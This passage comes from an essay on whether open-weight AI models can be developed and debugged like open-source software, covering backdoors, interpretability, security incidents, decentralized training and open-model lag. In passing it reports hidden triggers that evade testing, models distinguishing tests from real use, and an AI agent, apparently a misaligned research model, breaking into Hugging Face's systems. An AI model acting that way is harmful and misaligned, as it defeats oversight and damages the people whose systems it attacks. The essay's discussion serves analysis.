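The fault is also very hard to notice in ordinary use. Nearly three quarters of the answers for the Tibetan control system were not vulnerable, and a customer who received a bad one would have no reason to blame the word "Tibet". Someone would find the pattern only by thinking of the right comparison and making it thousands of times. CrowdStrike acknowledged that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate.

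Someone who plants a behaviour in a model can choose a trigger that nobody would anticipate. The xz attacker had to leave code somewhere, and Andres Freund traced a half-second delay back to it. A model with a hidden trigger may behave normally until somebody uses the trigger, and its developer leaves no suspicious text for a reader to find. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which further weakens testing.

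### How far can outsiders read the weights?

Supporters of open weights can reply that CrowdStrike's study shows why it is useful to be able to download a model. CrowdStrike could not have told a fault in the model from a filter placed in front of it if it had used only DeepSeek's own service. Liu and colleagues also benefited from downloadable weights. They gave 500 mathematics questions to the base model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote words like "Aha" and "wait" before the reasoning training that people had credited with producing them. Owners of closed models rarely let outsiders test a model at such an early stage.

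Bengio and colleagues agree that open weights let more people study a model and make it more likely that someone will find harmful flaws, "though this is not guaranteed". Amodei said in the 2025 interview that closed services were beginning to offer similar access. Customers could already fine-tune some closed models, and Anthropic was looking at ways to let them examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while answering. But the owner of a closed model decides how much outsiders may see.

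Access to a model's weights helps in tracing faults only if someone can interpret them. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, advanced in November 2026, when Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small neural networks and asked what each network did (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra had no tools, but it recognised from 17,253 weights that one network played the video game Breakout.

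They then asked Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight language model, at mathematics without the usual training. According to the model's documentation, it could get stuck in loops. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* reports that Astra traced the looping to particular weights and changed 131,072 of them, or 0.016% of the model's total, in two of its 24 layers. The share of attempts that hit the length limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, and the score on a standard mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The score probably rose mostly because the model could finish more of its answers, rather than because it had learned much mathematics.

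This is an example of Linus's law applied to model weights. The symptom was public, an outside reader traced it to a place in the model, and the fix was small enough for anyone to download and check. Outsiders could not have done any of this if the weights had been secret.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, was less impressed. He thought a smart human researcher could have done all of it, because the game networks came with labelled inputs, a few lines of ordinary code reveal which parts of the screen they attend to, and the language model had one specific problem. This makes the result less surprising but doesn't weaken Raymond's argument, which requires only that somebody find the fix. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got an open-weight model to do some of the game recognition at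 home.

The limits of size and evidence are more troubling. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praised the team for releasing complete logs, but noted that some of the team's eight experiments cover thousands of trials while others rest on three or four toy problems. According to Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, the technique has so far worked only on small networks or as sparse edits to existing models. Kimi K3 has about 3,500 times as many parameters as the repaired Qwen model. Endless looping is also an unusually obvious fault, whereas users could miss R1's 20 extra vulnerable answers in 250. Amodei's remark that we can't see inside a model was therefore too sweeping by the end of 2026, but it was still fair for most faults in large models.

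### After someone finds the fault

Most faults in a model's weights cannot be fixed by patching a line of code. Developers usually train the model further on examples of better behaviour. This may change a great many weights at once, so they then have to test whether anything else has become worse.

This makes it hard to accept help from strangers. Torvalds can read a ten-line change and judge whether it does what its author says, but a developer who receives a corrected set of weights sees millions of slightly different numbers. If two outsiders each fix a different fault by further training, the fixes may work separately but interfere when combined. People do merge models, sometimes with good results, but they have to test the merged model to learn how it behaves. Open-weight projects therefore have no routine equivalent of the stream of small, readable changes that built Linux. The Qwen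 edit suggests one may be possible, since it was small and confined to a known place.

Old copies of an open model can also stay in use after a fault is found. A hosting site can take the model down, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that others may have stored it or posted it elsewhere. Companies that have built products on the model inherit its flaws, and the developer cannot make them adopt an update. The owner of a closed model can correct it for every user at once.

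Open-source software has never had a recall either, and plenty of servers run old versions for years. But people who run a vulnerable server have good reason to install the patch, because the flaw endangers them. Users have the same reason to update a model that loops or writes insecure code. When the fault is that a model will help with an attack, though, the user who matters most is the attacker, who prefers the old version. Users can also remove safeguards from an open-weight model much more easily than from a closed one.

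### Attackers and defenders

The signatories of the July 2026 letter believed that wide access would favor defenders, and an incident from that month seemed to support them. An AI agent had broken into some of the systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters, which could not tell a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it never left the company.

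The attacker was mainly an unreleased internal research model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. So keeping the weights private had not prevented the attack, and public weights had helped with the response. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told *Fortune* that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that Delangue's business is built around open models. Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure, saying that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

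That caution seems right. The incident is good evidence that defenders should have a capable model under their own control, but it doesn't support Linus's law, because GLM-5.2 was useful as a tool and nobody had to find a fault in it. A closed provider could have met the same need by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer filters. If a model answers defenders without any check on who they are, it will also answer attackers.

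The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, made an argument closer to Raymond's in a reply to Amodei. He wrote that open-source maintainers who can't get into a laboratory's security programme miss bugs they could have found with a strong model, while determined attackers will get hold of such models or train their own. If models are now the best at reviewing code, restricting them leaves public code with fewer good reviewers. He also considered leaks a greater danger than releases, because a single insider can leak a closed model, whereas developers test open models before release and usually publish them after similar models have been on sale for some time.

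This reasoning is strongest for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can write a patch and distribute it worldwide in hours. In the July statement from Anthropic, Amodei gave biology as a counterexample. He feared that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case, and he cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Defenders might use the same model to design a vaccine sooner, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people.

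Antirez did not think open models had reached that point. If they do, he wrote, developers can leave the dangerous branches of science out of the training data and still have a useful model. Bengio and colleagues offer some support for this, reporting that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, although the model may also lose some beneficial abilities. But the developer has to remove the material before release, when outsiders have not yet had a chance to examine the model.

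## Can a leading AI model be built the way Linux was?

Raymond's bazaar method needs a program that already runs, work that strangers can do separately, and computers so cheap that only skilled attention is scarce. Outsiders can run a published model, but somebody has to pretrain it first, which takes many expensive chips working closely together, and volunteers rarely own those. Companies have therefore built the leading open models in private and released them when they were ready.

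### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek pretrained V3, a base model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It then trained V3 to reason and called the result R1. R1's licence was about as open as a licence can be, but DeepSeek developed the model in cathedral style. Its own staff did the work, and outsiders saw R1 only when it was finished.

DeepSeek also withheld the training data and the full training code. Outsiders could run R1 and train it further, but they couldn't repeat its original training or check which texts DeepSeek had used.

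DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gave a training cost of about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. The V3 figure is easy to misread because it covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research, trial runs, wages and the price of buying the chips. Volunteers building a rival would have to pay for their failed experiments too.

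Most developers of open models withhold something similar. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI, which requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. Smith, Patel and colleagues explain in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) that under this definition developers need not release all their training data, but must give "sufficiently detailed information" about it. In August 2026 Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the definition requires. Some people think the data should count as a model's source code, since the weights derive from it. Others reply that privacy, licensing and consent can make the data impossible to publish.

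### Why pretraining is hard to share out

People looking for a bug hardly need to talk to each other, but the machines pretraining a model have to exchange results constantly. Each machine processes different text and calculates how every weight should change. The machines then average these changes, update the weights and start on the next batch of text. A machine that missed the exchange would be working on an outdated copy of the model.

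Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each takes up two bytes. One full update is then 140 gigabytes. A connection that uploads 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second takes 11,200 seconds, or about three hours, to send it. If training takes 100,000 updates, sending them all takes more than 35 years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a similar calculation for a model the size of V3, which would take about 5,000 years to train in this simple way at 60 megabits per second, a typical consumer upload speed.

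DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, then sends only the total change since the last exchange. The participants average their changes and continue from the same new weights. In the example above, 100,000 exchanges become 200, and the time spent sending them falls from 35 years to 26 days. Participants can reduce this time further by rounding the numbers coarsely or sending only the largest changes.

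But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them is less useful than computing a single update jointly. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.

### Models trained over the Internet

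The largest model to complete pretraining over the Internet by late 2026 appears to be Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that it has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but it did slightly worse on several other tests. The network had therefore roughly matched a well-known open model released more than two and a half years earlier, in July 2023.

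Anyone could join the run without permission, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, estimates that renting them cost about $50 an hour and concludes that almost nobody could take part. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 contributing to each update on average.

Covenant-72B partly solved the problem of accepting weights from strangers. A program checked samples of the updates by measuring whether they improved the model's predictions, so nobody had to read the numbers. Participants earned rewards for useful work, but they contributed only computing power and all followed the same procedure. Raymond wanted a crowd because its members think differently, whereas these participants had no influence over the model's design.

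Another way to train over the Internet is to split the model so that each machine holds only a few of its layers, which lets people join with much cheaper equipment. *Agora* (2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained for 40 days on 500 billion tokens. These contributors are much closer to Raymond's volunteers, but the model is small. Orion-100B, with 100 billion parameters, was larger than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Covenant's total. It ran on 48 rented chips in five American data centres, and Cruz presents it as a feasibility test.

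At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed runs of this kind had used about one-thousandth as much computation as the largest models of the time. Covenant-72B did not change that gap much, because it used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations (by the usual rule of six per parameter per token), which is within the range Epoch AI had already counted. But the computation used in such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models.

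Epoch AI doubts that slow connections will stop these projects. It thinks collecting enough chips will be harder, and it doesn't expect the projects to catch up this decade. The best precedent for pooling volunteers' computers is Folding@home, which uses them to simulate proteins. At its peak, the network could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation.

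### A cathedral with a bazaar around it

Volunteers don't have to pretrain anything if they can build on what a company has released. Users of Emacs and MATLAB already built on software that others had released. Hugging Face hosts a huge number of models that people have adapted from somebody else's. Paper Instruments, for example, trained the open model GLM-5.3 Flash further for office work. *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (Paper Instruments, 2026) reports that the new model scored an average of 4.1 points higher across six tests and wrote 6.5% fewer tokens.

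It is less clear how much of this activity is collaboration. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, studied 348,181 models on Hugging Face. They found that 1% of the models accounted for 99% of downloads, and over 70% had never been downloaded. Open-source software also has a few popular projects and many that nobody uses, so this is weak evidence against a bazaar. Stronger evidence is that 89% of developers had no collaborators in the model repositories. The study may understate how much developers rely on each other, because a person who adapts a company's model and posts it separately builds on other people's work without joining their project. But people who fine-tune the same model separately usually end up with separate models, whereas Emacs users could install several extensions at once and rewrote each other's until they were stable.

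O'Reilly's point that a community needs separable parts as well as a licence helps to explain this. In the mid-1990s Netscape and Microsoft tried to put every feature into their own web servers, while the open-source Apache server stayed small, let anyone attach extensions, and was far ahead within a few years. Unix had succeeded as a collaborative project even under AT&T's proprietary licence. Model weights are more like OpenOffice, with its single large block of code, because nobody can take out the part that does arithmetic and give it to another volunteer to improve.

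The parts around a model are easier to divide. Addy Osmani, who runs a conference with O'Reilly, told O'Reilly that almost none of the people he works with change weights, but they constantly rewrite the harness, the software and instructions that control how a model uses tools and carries out a task. This fits Raymond's account of Emacs and MATLAB well, but it is a weaker argument for open weights than it first appears, because MATLAB's core is closed and people can write harnesses for closed models too.

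Open weights matter more if the owner of a closed model starts to take over the part that outsiders can edit. O'Reilly cites a warning from Drew Breunig, another writer on AI, that laboratories are doing this by training more of a product's behaviour into the weights with each new version. A developer who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep the old version or retrain it.

### Building the core in public

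Some organisations open up the core as well. The American non-profit Ai2 makes the Olmo models, and its paper *Olmo 3* describes a 2025 release that covers every stage of development and lets people trace the model back to its training data. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained Apertus on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla notes, released it with its data and training code. These projects let outsiders repeat and study the work, which they can't do with R1. Still, an organisation can build a fully open model the cathedral way if its staff make all the decisions before anyone else sees it.

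BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, involved far more outsiders. More than 1,000 volunteers from over 70 countries worked on the model and its training data, according to Osborne and colleagues. So volunteers can share much of the work on a large model, such as choosing data and designing tests. BLOOM's organisers still needed a French public supercomputer to train it.

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel went further and proposed building models the way people build open-source software. Contributors would submit small updates that changed only some of a model's parameters. Maintainers would test the updates, merge the good ones and track versions, so a community could keep improving one model for years. GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small Qwen model was roughly the kind of update Raffel had in mind. But merging many such updates remains difficult, and someone still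 has to pretrain a model before others can patch it.

Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, makes the training process itself public. Its largest model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) writes that the team documented the whole run on GitHub, including the design, the data and a prediction of the result. Anyone could follow the training live, before it was clear that the run would work. This follows Raymond's advice to show unfinished work much more closely than releasing the weights at the end does.

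Marin also shows why Raymond's remark about skilled attention doesn't apply to leading AI models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing power through their foundation (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). All of Marin's full-time engineers work for Open Athena, a non-profit. The team got 768 chips on 15 July and had to produce a model by December. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) recalls asking every week whether to start training or spend another week making the chips run more efficiently. The run finished on 5 November. Marin had time for only one full-size attempt, whereas an open-source programmer can release a correction to a bad design choice the next day.

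Outsiders may be able to help more with the experiments that come before such an attempt. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese-language article, reports that Marin first trained four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the computation planned for the final run. The team noticed abnormal training signals in these models and added a correction to keep the large run stable. A university group could test an idea at the smaller end of that range and send Marin the code. Whoever had the chips would still decide what to try at full size.

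Marin's team aimed to approach the frontier, according to Dial, and did not expect to take the lead. Dial also says that a model meant to be people's first choice is worth little unless it matches the best. Snowball, an earlier Marin model, was nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size, according to *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026). Feuer says that very little good data is public for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores, and that other new laboratories buy such data privately.

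### How far behind are open models?

Models that companies build in private and then release with open weights are much closer to the best closed ones. On 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model was five points behind the best closed one on Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to Mozilla. The average gap had been eight points, or about four months. Mozilla also estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the research group METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete.

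The gap varies by task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 led a ranking for building websites, in which developers vote without knowing which model did the work. But Anthropic's Fable 5 was 92 rating points ahead of K3 on professional tasks. By the usual formula for such ratings, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

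These figures compare models that anyone can download with models that the public cannot. They are weak evidence about cathedrals and bazaars, because DeepSeek and Moonshot also develop their models in private. A company could close the gap by training a better model in secret and then releasing the weights. Snowball's longer delay is more relevant to Raymond's claim, but it isn't a fair test either, since Marin had only about ten full-time staff and depended on donated chips. The figures also leave out models that laboratories have not released.

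A steady lag may seem to support an old criticism of open source. In the 1990s an internal Microsoft memo compared Linux's imitation of Unix to "chasing taillights". Its author thought an open project could catch up with existing products but would need massive management to go further. Raymond (1999), in *On Originality and the Bazaar*, answered that open-source programmers had created Emacs and the World Wide Web without following anyone. He also read the 22 announcements posted in one day on a site that listed new software, and judged that three might advance the state of the art.

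The charge is unfair to the companies that publish weights. DeepSeek invented GRPO, and researchers elsewhere adopted and improved it. But Raymond's claim that a bazaar lets anyone with a good idea gather helpers is less convincing for AI than it was for software. Someone with a new idea for pretraining can find interested people online, but has to persuade whoever controls the chips before anyone can test it on a large model. Smith and colleagues observe that limited access to computing power restricts who can take part even when the code and models are open.

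Distillation makes the charge harder to judge. A developer can put millions of questions to a closed model and train another model on the answers, which is usually much cheaper than learning to produce such answers independently. If open-weight developers depend on this, they need somebody else to stay ahead of them. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek denied deliberately copying OpenAI's answers, but accepted that the web pages it used for pretraining may have contained some.

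Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason by rewarding answers that a program could check, a method that doesn't need another model's answers. Open-weight developers also learn from published research, and closed laboratories can use whatever open ones publish. A lag of about four months could come from copying, from having fewer chips or from both. Outsiders could judge better if they could see the developers' training data, but most developers withhold it.
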